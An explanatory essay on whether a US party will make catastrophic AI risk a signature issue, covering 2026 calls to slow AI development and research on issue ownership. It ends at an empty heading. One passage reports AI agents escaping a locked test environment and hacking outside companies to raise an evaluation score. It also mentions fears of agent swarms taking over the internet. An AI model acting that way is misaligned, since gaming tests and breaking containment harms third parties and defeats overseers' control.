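# Whether a major political party will make AI risk a signature issue

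## What it would mean for a party to adopt AI risk

AI risk is the danger of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. The harm could come from loss of control, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot stop, or from grave misuse, such as a terrorist group getting help with a biological weapon. Researchers and governments had argued about the danger for years, mostly without voters noticing. It entered a national campaign in the United States in 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies asked for slower development seven weeks before the midterm elections.

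Whether a major party will take up AI risk depends more on how parties work than on AI. Democrats and Republicans hold positions on hundreds of subjects but fight elections on perhaps half a dozen. A signature issue is one of that half dozen. It is near the top of the party's program and legislative priorities, the party's leaders emphasize it in speeches and advertising, and voters associate it with the party.

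### Five tests

Each part of that definition leaves a public record that anyone can check.

1. **The party program.** American parties call it the platform, and delegates adopt it at the national convention in the summer of a presidential election year. A mention is cheap, since the Democratic platform of 2024 ran to some ninety pages. A place near the front means more, as does a commitment specific enough for opponents to attack.
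2. **The leader's speeches.** A party out of the White House has no single leader until it picks a presidential nominee. Before mid-2028 the people to watch among Democrats are therefore the congressional leaders and the main presidential hopefuls. After that it is the nominee's convention address and everyday campaign speech.
3. **The share of advertising.** Campaigns pay for airtime, so their ads show what strategists believe will move votes. For a sense of scale, Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*, reported that by early October one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centers. Lehane runs global affairs at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and has a stake in how people read the election.
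4. **The bills put first.** In recent Congresses the rules of the House of Representatives have set aside the first ten bill numbers for the Speaker, who leads the majority. Democrats gave H.R. 1 to voting and ethics reform in both 2019 and 2021, which told everyone what they wanted to stand for even though neither bill became law.
5. **Voters' association of party and issue.** Pollsters ask which party would handle a problem better, and sometimes which party cares about it more.

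Republicans passed all five tests on immigration in 2024. The first promise in their platform was to seal the border, Donald Trump talked about immigration at nearly every rally, and Republican campaigns spent heavily on ads about it. The first bill Trump signed in 2025, the Laken Riley Act, expanded the detention of immigrants charged with theft. Polls showed the party with a clear lead on the issue throughout.

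Some of the tests are easier to meet than others. Adding a paragraph to the platform takes a party almost no effort, and a handful of committed members can introduce a bill without the rest of the party's involvement. Advertising on the issue and getting voters to associate the party with it are harder to do without real commitment. A party that met only the first and fourth tests would have a legislative specialty that most voters would never hear of.

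### AI risk and the AI backlash

All five tests are misleading if they count the AI backlash as concern about AI risk. The backlash is the wider public discontent over data centers, electricity bills, job losses, harm to children and the power of technology companies, and much of what American politicians said about AI in 2026 was part of it. A party can campaign on all of these issues without mentioning the risk of catastrophe.

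A local data center moratorium is a backlash policy. A county or town stops issuing permits for new data centers, the warehouses of servers that train and run AI models, while officials study the load on the power grid and water supply. Similar local limits are popular. Trahan (2026) wrote in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers in November and chose limits in all but one. Lehane described data centers as a stand-in for worries about affordability and corporate power, and as something tangible to oppose when the technology itself seems impossible to slow.

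One kind of AI risk policy is a compulsory outside audit of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires such audits. It also requires large developers to publish how they plan to reduce what the statute calls "catastrophic risks" (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance annually, starting in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those are small sums for an industry in which one company, Anthropic, has laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, so any force the law has will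 have to come from the audits and disclosures.

The two policies address mostly different problems. A moratorium in one county may send the servers to the next, and it doesn't stop a developer from releasing a badly tested model. An audit doesn't lower a household's electricity bill. Some proposals could fit either category, such as a nationwide halt to data center construction that its sponsors defend as a way to slow frontier development. Such a proposal should be classified by the reason its sponsors give voters. It counts as AI risk if they campaign on the danger of losing control of AI, and as part of the backlash if they campaign on utility rates.

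Politicians have reasons to blur the line between opposition to data centers and concern about AI risk. Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, inferred from the local votes that Americans no longer want AI companies setting their own rules, and used that conclusion to argue for a bill on catastrophic risk. The votes don't support that much, because someone who votes to keep a data center away from a subdivision may have no opinion about model audits.

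### The setting at the end of 2026

American candidates usually face voters twice, first in a primary, where voters choose a party's candidate for an office, and then in the general election, where the parties' candidates run against each other. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories that year.

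Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and take control in January 2027. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they flipped seven Senate seats to reach at least 54 of 100. By November 22 they had secured 258 of 435 House seats, which CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* (2026) described as the largest majority either party has won in three decades. The winners range from democratic socialists to moderates who carried states Trump had won, and Mesa expected each wing to claim credit for the victory.

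Trump remains president until January 2029. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house (290 votes in a full House). Democrats can therefore choose which bills come first but cannot enact them without Republican help. For the next two years, the fourth test will measure what the party wants voters to see much more than what it can enact.

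No comprehensive federal law on frontier AI exists, though members of Congress have proposed several. Three states have filled part of the gap:

- California, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, and in force since January 2026.
- New York, with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act.
- Illinois, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and most of which takes effect in January 2027.

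Illinois drew heavily on the other two laws but added the outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explained that the statute also requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report significant incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Lawmakers told Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. A client note from another law firm, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), described the result as essentially a national framework. Democratic governors signed all three laws, which suggests that interest in the subject lies more with Democrats, but state laws are a long way from a national campaign.

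The main fight in Washington so far has been over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. By Trahan's account, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. The White House then failed to get the ban into a defense bill and ordered the Justice Department to pursue states that had passed AI protections. But in the early summer of 2026, administration officials restricted the release of several frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, case by case and with few published rules, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

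### The calls to slow down, July to November 2026

Politicians might still treat AI risk as a specialist subject if the industry had not raised it so loudly. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said afterwards that the world might have to "pace" AI development so that society could adapt.

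A week later employees of rival companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it had 1,224 signers and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The letter asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but it did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan reported that the signers were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals.

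Elected politicians joined in on September 3. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing development, with outside parties verifying it. The statement came from the lawmakers with the most experience of the subject, the five Democratic state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws. They still wanted government action but expected AI to move faster than governments could, so they turned to the industry, even though its own employees had asked government for help.

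The largest push came on September 12, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for a slower pace. Days earlier, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic and accused both that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the July break-in showed what a group of misaligned agents would attempt, and Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with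 authoritarian governments. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, rather than halting development.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed within an hour, Altman by half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, in the evening. The election was 51 days away. Berkowitz wrote that legislators suddenly saw a chance to gain politically, and that some were begging the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced systems.

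Others distrusted the person making the appeal. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government and said that otherwise the appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that an unregulated race invites the worst outcomes, but asked why the public should let the industry police itself when the man proposing the plan ran the company that was winning.

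On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026) interpreted it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as making self-regulation the official response. Amodei signed it but called it only a start. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining federal legislation with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development, while again rejecting a pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

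These months gave politicians a list of measures they could borrow. Any party that wants to use it faces a difficulty, because the backlash is partly anger at technology companies, and the best-known plan for reducing AI risk comes from the head of such a company.

### The question as a test

Lehane predicts that AI will be the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election but admits that nobody knows how it will show up. That prediction could come true without either party adopting AI risk.

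A major party will have made AI risk a signature issue if, by election day on November 7, 2028, either the Democrats or the Republicans have met all five of the following tests, specifically on catastrophic harm from AI. The platform must feature the risk prominently and promise a binding federal measure, such as compulsory outside audits. The nominee must raise it in the convention speech and keep raising it at campaign stops. At least one in ten of the party's ads must mention it, which is half the share that Lehane gives for data centers in 2026. Party leaders must give a frontier safety bill one of the reserved bill numbers or an early vote. Polls must show that clearly more voters name that party than its rival as the one that cares about the risk or would handle it better. The exact cut-offs are judgment calls, and someone else might reasonably set the one for ads at one in twenty.

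Anything short of that counts as a no, even if the result would please people worried about AI. Examples include a Democratic landslide won on electricity bills and children's safety, or a strong law that both parties passed together in 2027, which would give voters little reason to credit either party. The first evidence will come in January 2027, when the new House leaders assign the low bill numbers.

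## How a party comes to own an issue

A party has the least control over the last of the five tests, whether voters associate the party with the issue. Political scientists call a lasting reputation of this kind "issue ownership." They have studied it for about four decades, mostly on old issues such as taxes, crime and health care. They can explain fairly well how parties keep such a reputation, but they know less about how a party acquires one on a new issue.

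### Shared goals and disputed ones

The standard model of party competition in the 1950s, best known from the work of the economist Anthony Downs, placed voters and parties along a line from left to right and assumed that people prefer the party nearest to them. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, objected that American politics looked very little like this. On some issues, which he called valence issues, nearly everybody wants the same result, so voters can't be arranged along a line. No party campaigns for corruption or recession, so parties compete over which would better prevent them. On a position issue, such as abortion, voters want different results and a party has to choose a side.

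AI risk can be a valence issue or a position issue, depending on how a politician frames it. Hardly anyone wants AI to cause a catastrophe, so the goal of preventing one is a valence issue. Whether the government should be able to block a model's release, or accept slower economic growth in return for more testing, is a position issue. Amodei and Sacks argued about means like these in September 2026.

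*Partisan Priorities* (Egan 2013) uses a stricter standard. On what Egan calls a consensus issue, liberals and conservatives share a goal, hold the federal government responsible for reaching it and want federal money spent on it. Examples include taxes, crime, education, health care, the environment and national security. Egan points out that openly opposing such goals would hurt either party. Egan argues that ownership means little on other issues, since no stance on guns or abortion improves a party's image with everyone. AI risk may not be a consensus issue yet, because people could dread a catastrophe and still think that preventing it is the companies' job.

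### Talking past each other

According to Egan, the British scholars Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the term issue ownership in 1983. They doubted that election campaigns are debates. As Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch recount in *The Limits of Issue Ownership Dynamics*, the early work held that each party mostly campaigns on the issues where voters already trust it and avoids those where they trust its rival, a practice known as selective emphasis.

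*Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) applied the idea to the United States. Petrocik describes ownership as a reputation that grows out of a "history of attention, initiative, and innovation" on a problem and persuades voters that one party is more committed to solving it. Campaigns matter because they affect which problems voters have in mind. A candidate whose party is trusted on crime only needs to get more people thinking about crime when they vote, without changing anyone's opinion about it.

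Petrocik tested this on presidential elections between 1960 and 1992. A content analysis of news reports showed that candidates emphasized different problems. Election results followed what people named in surveys as the country's most important problems. Those concerns also had a significant effect on individual votes after Petrocik controlled for the standard predictors. The period included only nine elections, so the individual votes are the stronger evidence.

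Some issues have no permanent owner. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik, Benoit and Hansen, 2003) calls these performance issues and includes the economy, the conduct of officials and the country's security among them. Which party benefits depends on events, as one candidate claims credit for good times or blames the other party for bad ones. If an AI disaster happened before 2029, Democrats could similarly blame the Republican president, whatever either party had said about the danger beforehand.

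Later research on selective emphasis has found mixed results. In some studies Egan reviews, the parties stress different issues, as the theory predicts, while in others candidates converge on whatever voters care about at the time.

### What owners actually do

Egan used thousands of questions from forty years of national surveys to compare three explanations of what people mean when they tell a pollster that one party would better "handle" an issue. They might prefer that party's policies, they might have noticed that conditions improve when it governs, or they might recognize that it gives the issue priority.

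Egan found little support for the first explanation. Over several decades, the typical voter was more likely to agree with Republicans about jobs policy and with Democrats about foreign policy, roughly the reverse of the parties' reputations. Evidence for the second explanation was also weak. Egan compared issue ownership with data on crime, air quality, taxes and health outcomes, and found that on most issues conditions were no more likely to improve when the trusted party held power.

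Egan did find evidence that parties own the issues they prioritize. Politicians and ordinary voters in each party name the issues it owns among the nation's most important problems and want more federal money for them. When the party governs, it passes more major laws and spends more on those issues. A party's reputation for handling a problem therefore seems to come mostly from effort. That would suit a party that took up AI risk, because nobody can easily observe a catastrophe that a law prevented. But Egan measured effort by laws and spending, which are harder to produce than speeches.

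Each party still owns most of the issues it owned in the 1970s. Egan traces how Republicans came to own the issue of taxes. Gallup had asked since 1947 whether federal income taxes were too high, and a majority nearly always said yes, but neither party had built its program around that opinion. Republicans traditionally cared more about balanced budgets, but activists changed that. Howard Jarvis worked with Republicans in California from the late 1960s and in 1978 won passage of Proposition 13, which added strict limits on property taxes to the state constitution. On the same day, a conservative activist, Jeffrey Bell, defeated a sitting Republican senator in the New Jersey primary. Republicans in Congress had already rallied behind a bill to cut tax rates by about 30 percent, and the bill became the centerpiece of Ronald Reagan's 1981 tax cuts.

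From then until 2012, Egan reports, surveys consistently gave Republicans the lead on taxes. Bill Clinton's efforts to cut taxes for families and the working poor barely reduced that lead. Likewise, Democrats kept their lead on health care after Republicans added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, in 2003.

### Being known for an issue and being trusted on it

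The word "handle" mixes competence ownership, the belief that a party is best able to deal with an issue, with associative ownership, which means that the party is the first to come to mind. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch separated the two in a Belgian study, *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* (2012). They measured association by asking people which party they spontaneously thought of for each issue, even if they disliked its position.

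Among 6,624 Flemish voters in a web panel, 95 percent associated the environment with the Greens, but only 59 percent counted the Greens among the most competent parties on it. How much voters liked a party correlated strongly with whether they judged it competent on an issue (0.68), but hardly at all with whether they associated it with the issue (0.05). Association is therefore the cleaner measure of ownership, since a Democrat who tells a pollster that Democrats would handle AI better may only be saying that they like Democrats.

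Associating a party with an issue affected votes only among people who considered the issue important. Even then, Walgrave and colleagues found an average effect of no more than a few percentage points across all issues and parties. A party could become famous for worrying about AI and gain almost no votes if the people who noticed did not base their votes on AI.

Parties have difficulty changing their reputations by talking. In two experiments during the Belgian campaigns of 2007 and 2009, Walgrave and colleagues inserted a fabricated thirty-second item into a recording of a real evening newscast. The item showed a party leader calmly explaining the party's position on an issue such as crime or the environment. Viewers who already liked the party rated it as more competent afterwards, and viewers who disliked it did not change their minds. *Steal me if you can!* (Tresch, Lefevere and Walgrave,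 2015) used a similar test to see whether parties could change which issues voters associated with them. Parties could not take over an issue that voters associated with another party, and they could strengthen the association with their own issues only briefly. An issue that no party owns is probably easier to claim, since no rival's reputation is in the way.

American partisans filter messages too. In an analysis published on the LSE's blog (2022), Democrats and Republicans each rated their own party as better on all six issues covered, but by a smaller margin on the other party's traditional issues, so reputation still had some effect. Independents' ratings matched traditional issue ownership more closely. The full sample saw essentially no difference between the parties on crime, long a Republican issue, so even an old reputation can fade.

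### Reasons to take up an issue without owning it

To acquire a new issue, a party has to campaign on one it doesn't yet own. One reason to do so is that the public is already worried about it. When an issue fills the news, a candidate who avoids it looks evasive, and an ad about it reaches people who are already thinking about it. Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar called campaigning on such issues "riding the wave" in a 1994 article. Their experiments with campaign ads suggested that candidates gain most from issues on which their party already has a good reputation, so public concern about an issue should help a party that owns it more than one that is new to it.

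Parties also take up issues because they are losing. An issue entrepreneur is a party that promotes a neglected issue and takes a position on it that differs substantially from the mainstream. *Issue Entrepreneurship and Multiparty Competition* (Hobolt and De Vries, 2015) predicted that parties would do this when they did badly in the main left-right contest, whether in votes, access to office or influence over policy. It also predicted that such a party would choose an issue on which its own members agree and its position is close to the average voter's. Data on European integration in 14 party systems from 1984 to 2006 strongly supported both predictions.

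The strategy is risky because, as Hobolt and De Vries point out, it may divide the party, put off some of its voters and complicate future coalition talks. But De Vries and Hobolt (2012), in *When dimensions collide*, found that parties that tried it on European integration did better in elections. All of this evidence concerns one issue in multiparty systems, where a party can do well with a tenth of the vote. American candidates usually need more votes than any rival to win a seat, so their parties have less room to offend existing supporters.

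A party may also choose an issue because it splits a rival's supporters. The rival then loses some of them whichever side it takes on this "wedge issue". European integration split large parties whose voters agreed about the economy but disagreed about the EU. AI risk could do the same to a party whose leaders wanted to build AI quickly but whose voters were nervous about it.

In *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), Kathleen Bawn and colleagues gave voters a secondary role. They described an American party as a coalition of interest groups and activists who work together to nominate candidates committed to their demands. Most voters don't follow politics closely enough to notice how far a nominee leans toward those groups, so the groups can ask for things that win no votes. On this view, a party takes up an issue because someone in the coalition insists on it.

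Egan's history of health care fits that description. Unions organized support for Medicare in the 1960s, and the Service Employees International Union, whose top priority was health care, spent more than $16 million on Barack Obama's campaign in 2008. But unions also helped defeat a national insurance plan in the mid-1970s because it didn't go far enough. Egan found that this pattern extends beyond health care. Activists are especially rigid on the issues their party owns, so its lawmakers respond less to changes in public opinion on those issues than on others. A party that came to own AI risk might find it hard to compromise on a bill.

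People who worry about AI risk have nothing like the unions' position in either party. The open letter of July 2026 had 1,224 signers, while the Service Employees union alone has about two million members.

### How large parties respond to small ones

New issues often enter politics through small parties. In *Competition Between Unequals*, Meguid (2005) studied green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries between 1970 and 2000 and concluded that their success depended heavily on what the large parties did. A large party can move toward or away from a small rival's position, as in the left-right model. It can also change how much attention the issue gets and which party voters see as owning it. Combining these options gives a large party three ways to respond to a small rival.

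| Reply | What the large party does | Attention to the issue | Who gets the credit | Effect on the small party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | Keeps quiet about it | Falls | No change | Loses votes |
| Accommodate | Adopts a similar position | Rises | Shifts to the large party | Loses votes |
| Oppose | Campaigns for the opposite position | Rises | Stays with the small party | Gains votes |

British Conservatives accommodated the National Front, a far-right party, in the 1970s. *Party Competition between Unequals*, the book in which Meguid (2008) developed the theory, describes how they tightened immigration controls and how Margaret Thatcher borrowed the image of a country "swamped" by foreigners. Opposing a small party makes sense when that party takes its votes from someone else. Meguid describes large parties using small ones as weapons against their main opponent. In the best-known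 example, the French Socialists' attacks on France's own National Front kept attention on a party that was hurting the mainstream right.

More recent work casts doubt on whether accommodation works. Tarik Abou-Chadi and Werner Krause found in *Radical right success and mainstream parties' anti-immigrant policy shifts* (2018) that large parties adjust their policies when a radical right challenger does well. But according to Good Authority's *Embracing populism doesn't hurt right-wing parties*, Krause, Abou-Chadi and Denis Cohen examined 350 strategies of mainstream parties across 108 elections from 1976 to 2017 and found no sign that accommodation weakened the challenger. Cohen told the University of Mannheim that moderate parties probably keep doing it because "they simply do not know what else to do".

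The two findings may be compatible. Meguid thought that a small party left alone for too long builds a following that large parties can't win back with later concessions. Many radical right parties in the newer data had been around for decades. No party has owned AI risk for nearly that long, so a large party that adopted it early could still expect to get the credit.

The United States has no influential small party that campaigns on AI. But party leaders can respond in the same ways to a faction or a primary challenger, and each large party can do so when the other raises the subject.

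### The party's sum

None of these scholars reduced the decision to a single sum. The formula below is a simplification that doesn't come from any of them, and it treats a party as if it cared only about the next election:

**Gain in vote margin = (share of voters who decide on the issue × the party's lead among them) − votes, donors and unity lost**

A party's gains and losses from an issue can be compared in percentage points of the vote, with lost donations and party quarrels converted into the votes they would lose the party. As an invented example, suppose that 3 percent of voters choose whom to vote for based on the issue and split 65 to 35 in the party's favor. That 30-point lead among them adds 0.9 points to the party's margin over its rival. If the stance drives away other voters worth 0.5 points, loses donations that would have added 0.3 and starts a quarrel that takes away 0.2,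 the party ends up 0.1 points worse off.

Because the first two terms multiply, a party gains nothing from a widely discussed subject if voters see no difference between the parties on it, and very little from a huge lead on a subject that decides few votes. The issue itself must also have produced the lead. The party gains nothing if the 65 percent would have voted for it anyway, so the example assumes that these voters would otherwise have split evenly.

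Meguid describes three ways a rival can respond when a party takes up an issue. Accommodating, or adopting a similar position, shrinks the party's lead on the issue. Dismissing the issue keeps the share of voters who care about it small. Opposing the party can increase both the lead and that share, which helps whichever side more of those voters support.

De Sio and Franklin (2012) tested a related idea, the issue yield model, in which parties weigh how badly an issue divides their supporters against the votes it might bring in. Donors aren't always a reason to avoid an issue. Yang and Williams (2025), in *Striking While the Iron Is Hot*, analyzed millions of donation records from the 2020 presidential election and found that left-leaning donations rose when some issues associated with Democrats were in the spotlight, and right-leaning donations fell when others were.

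The formula's weakest part is its assumption that parties only want votes. Strom (1990), in *A Behavioral Theory of Competitive Political Parties*, pointed out that scholars had separate models for parties that seek votes, office and policy, each with its own problems. A party might take up AI risk even if the formula showed a net loss of votes, either because its leaders sincerely feared a catastrophe or because its activists left it no choice.

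### An issue nobody owns

The theories make conflicting predictions about an issue with no owner. Selective emphasis implies that both parties will mostly ignore it, since neither has a reputation to exploit, or will fold it into a subject they already own, as Republicans could by treating AI risk as a national security issue. Riding the wave implies that both will talk about it while it is in the news and lose interest when the coverage fades. The evidence on campaign emphasis is too mixed to settle which is more likely.

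Under the entrepreneurship theory, the losing party is more likely to take up AI risk. In 2025 that was the Democrats, who held neither the White House nor either house of Congress. They have less reason to gamble on an unfamiliar issue now that they have won a landslide that owed little to AI risk. Congressional Republicans have more reason than before to look for a new issue, but taking up this one would mean opposing their own president. Bawn and colleagues would look at which party's groups make demands about AI, whatever the election result. Meguid's work suggests that both parties will keep quiet about AI risk until a challenger starts taking votes from them.

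The accounts also conflict on how far a party should stand apart from its rivals. Egan argues that parties come to own issues on which everyone shares the goal, while Hobolt and De Vries expect an entrepreneur to take a position unlike the mainstream one. If both American parties promise safe AI, neither will have an advantage. If one proposes binding limits and the other rejects them, voters can tell the two apart, but the party proposing limits needs most of the voters who care about the issue to agree with it. The Republicans of the 1970s combined the two approaches by offering a distinctive plan for deep cuts to reach a goal that most people already held.

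Republicans took about three years to get from Proposition 13 to a federal tax law, and they had to win the presidency and the Senate in between. Before the 2028 election, Democrats are unlikely to build the kind of record Egan describes, because Trump can veto their bills. But voters' association of a party with an issue depends more on the party's steady attention than on enacted laws, so Democrats could still become the party voters think of first on AI risk.

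## How earlier issues were taken up by parties

Parties have taken up new issues in very different ways, and few issues have moved as fast as the tax revolt of 1978. American politicians divided over abortion well before their voters did. Environmental protection had support in both parties before it gradually became a Democratic cause. A mass movement got a nuclear freeze into the Democratic platform but did not get the nominee to campaign on it. In Britain, a small party pushed a large one into promising a referendum.

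### Abortion

Activists were already fighting over state abortion laws in the late 1960s. The Supreme Court made abortion a national issue in 1973 when it recognized a right to it in *Roe v. Wade*, but neither party in Congress had a clear position. In *Abortion*, Adams (1997) used 176 House and Senate votes between 1973 and 1994 to calculate what share of each party's votes were pro-choice each year. Until 1979, Senate Republicans split in about the same proportion as House Democrats. The parties then moved apart, and by the end of the period over 80 percent of Democrats were voting pro-choice and a similar share of Republicans were voting pro-life.

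Voters crossed over on abortion close to a decade after the parties split on it in Congress. Adams used the General Social Survey, a national poll in which roughly 30,000 people had answered the same six questions about abortion since 1972. Republican voters were on average more pro-choice than Democratic voters until the late 1980s, even though Republicans in Congress had for years been less pro-choice in their votes than Democrats.

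Overall opinion on abortion barely changed in those twenty years, so Adams inferred that people had changed parties more than they had changed their minds. Among the quarter of respondents most opposed to abortion, Democrats led in party identification by 35 points in 1972 and trailed by 18 in 1992. Their lead hardly changed among the most pro-choice third, but it also fell by 19 points among people with mixed views, which suggests that Democrats were losing support for other reasons too.

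Adams found almost no members of Congress who switched sides on abortion and concluded that the parties had changed through turnover. If pro-life Republicans had even a slightly better chance of winning than pro-choice ones, the difference would compound over some 470 races every two years. Adams cites interviews by David Brady and Edward Schwartz showing that pro-life groups mobilized against pro-choice Republicans in Senate primaries. But turnover may not explain all of the change. *From Personal to Partisan*, a study of California state legislators, showed that voting on abortion became more partisan even among long-serving members. Karol's *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009) also emphasizes sitting politicians who adapt to the groups in their party's coalition.

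Scholars still disagree about whether the parties led voters on abortion or followed them. Adams had too few years of data for a proper statistical test and relied partly on the argument that Democrats in Congress would have become less pro-choice if they had been following their own voters. O'Brian (2019), in *Before Reagan*, looked further back and found that by 1970 voters who opposed abortion already tended to hold conservative views on civil rights, Vietnam and feminism. That gave Republicans a reason to oppose abortion rights once the issue became prominent. Erikson (2024), in *Abortion Opinion and Partisan Choice*, followed the same people from 1982 to 1997 and found that, among voters engaged with ideology, views on abortion changed party loyalty more often than the reverse.

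These findings can be reconciled. Voters' opinions came first and gave activists support to build on, but voters switched parties only after politicians had taken sides. AI risk could follow the same order, provided that people's views on it already line up with their other political views.

Adams was testing a theory by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, who expected lasting changes in party loyalty only from issues that stay prominent for years and are "easy", meaning that people can form an opinion without expert knowledge. Abortion met both conditions, but AI risk may not. The pro-life movement won its central demand in 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*, 43 years after the parties in Congress began to divide over abortion.

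### The environment

Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* warned about pesticides in 1962, and by the first Earth Day in 1970 pollution was a national worry. Smog covered Los Angeles, and the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland had caught fire. Politicians in both parties responded. Richard Nixon, a Republican, proposed the Environmental Protection Agency and signed the Endangered Species Act. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, notes that observers have seen Nixon's support for environmental protection as opportunistic, which suggests that a Republican at the time could expect to gain politically from it.

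The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their votes. Karol used these ratings to follow the parties from 1969 to 2016. Democrats scored somewhat higher from the start, but most members had mixed records, and many northeastern Republicans voted with environmentalists. Party mattered more and more from the late 1970s on, and by 2015 most members scored near one end of the scale or the other. Newman and colleagues (2015) cite several earlier studies that found the same widening gap, including one by Charles Shipan and William Lowry (2001).

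Republican gains in the South and the oil states do not appear to be the main reason the parties diverged. Karol looked at states with one senator from each party. Both senators answer to the same electorate, so the gap between them should have stayed small if geography were the main cause, but it was about as wide as the gap in the whole Senate.

Karol attributes more of the change to organized groups. The League called Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and Gerald Ford "hopeless" in 1976 but endorsed neither. It endorsed Carter in 1980, when he ran against Ronald Reagan, and has backed every Democratic nominee since. Businesses that disliked environmental rules moved toward Republicans. Oil and gas donors already gave 62 percent of their contributions to Republicans in 1990, and coal donors gave 59 percent. Both shares later rose steeply. Democrats risked little by taking the environmental side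 because many of its opponents were already funding Republicans.

The lasting split among voters over the environment began roughly a dozen years after the one in Congress, although researchers describe the earlier gap between voters differently. The Society Pages, a sociology site, reports that Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap found a steady gap between Democratic and Republican voters on environmental spending from 1974 to 1990 and a growing one afterwards. Jeffrey Heninger's *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, published by AI Impacts, uses their data but describes a gap of about ten points in the 1970s that closed by the end of the 1980s and then reopened. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar levels of concern about climate change when it first attracted political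 attention.

Democrats gained a loyal constituency and its donors from their alliance with environmentalists, who gained a reliable ally but had to adjust to the party's other allies. Karol (2019), in *Red, Green, and Blue*, describes how environmentalists embraced immigration reform, joined unions on trade and helped civil rights groups in fights over judges. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger argues that this was a bad bargain because partisanship made laws harder to pass without making the cause more popular. He urges other movements to avoid becoming partisan.

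Heninger blames activists' choices. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of this research, environmentalists courted Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive, which left an opening for fossil fuel companies. A critic found serious flaws in the underlying report and wrote in *A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* that an academic conference should reject it. Karol's ratings are also a reason not to put too much weight on those choices, since Congress was dividing before most of them. But the partisan split wasn't inevitable everywhere. Heninger cites a 2021 Pew Research Center survey that found no significant partisan gap on climate in seven of 17 advanced economies.

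### The nuclear freeze

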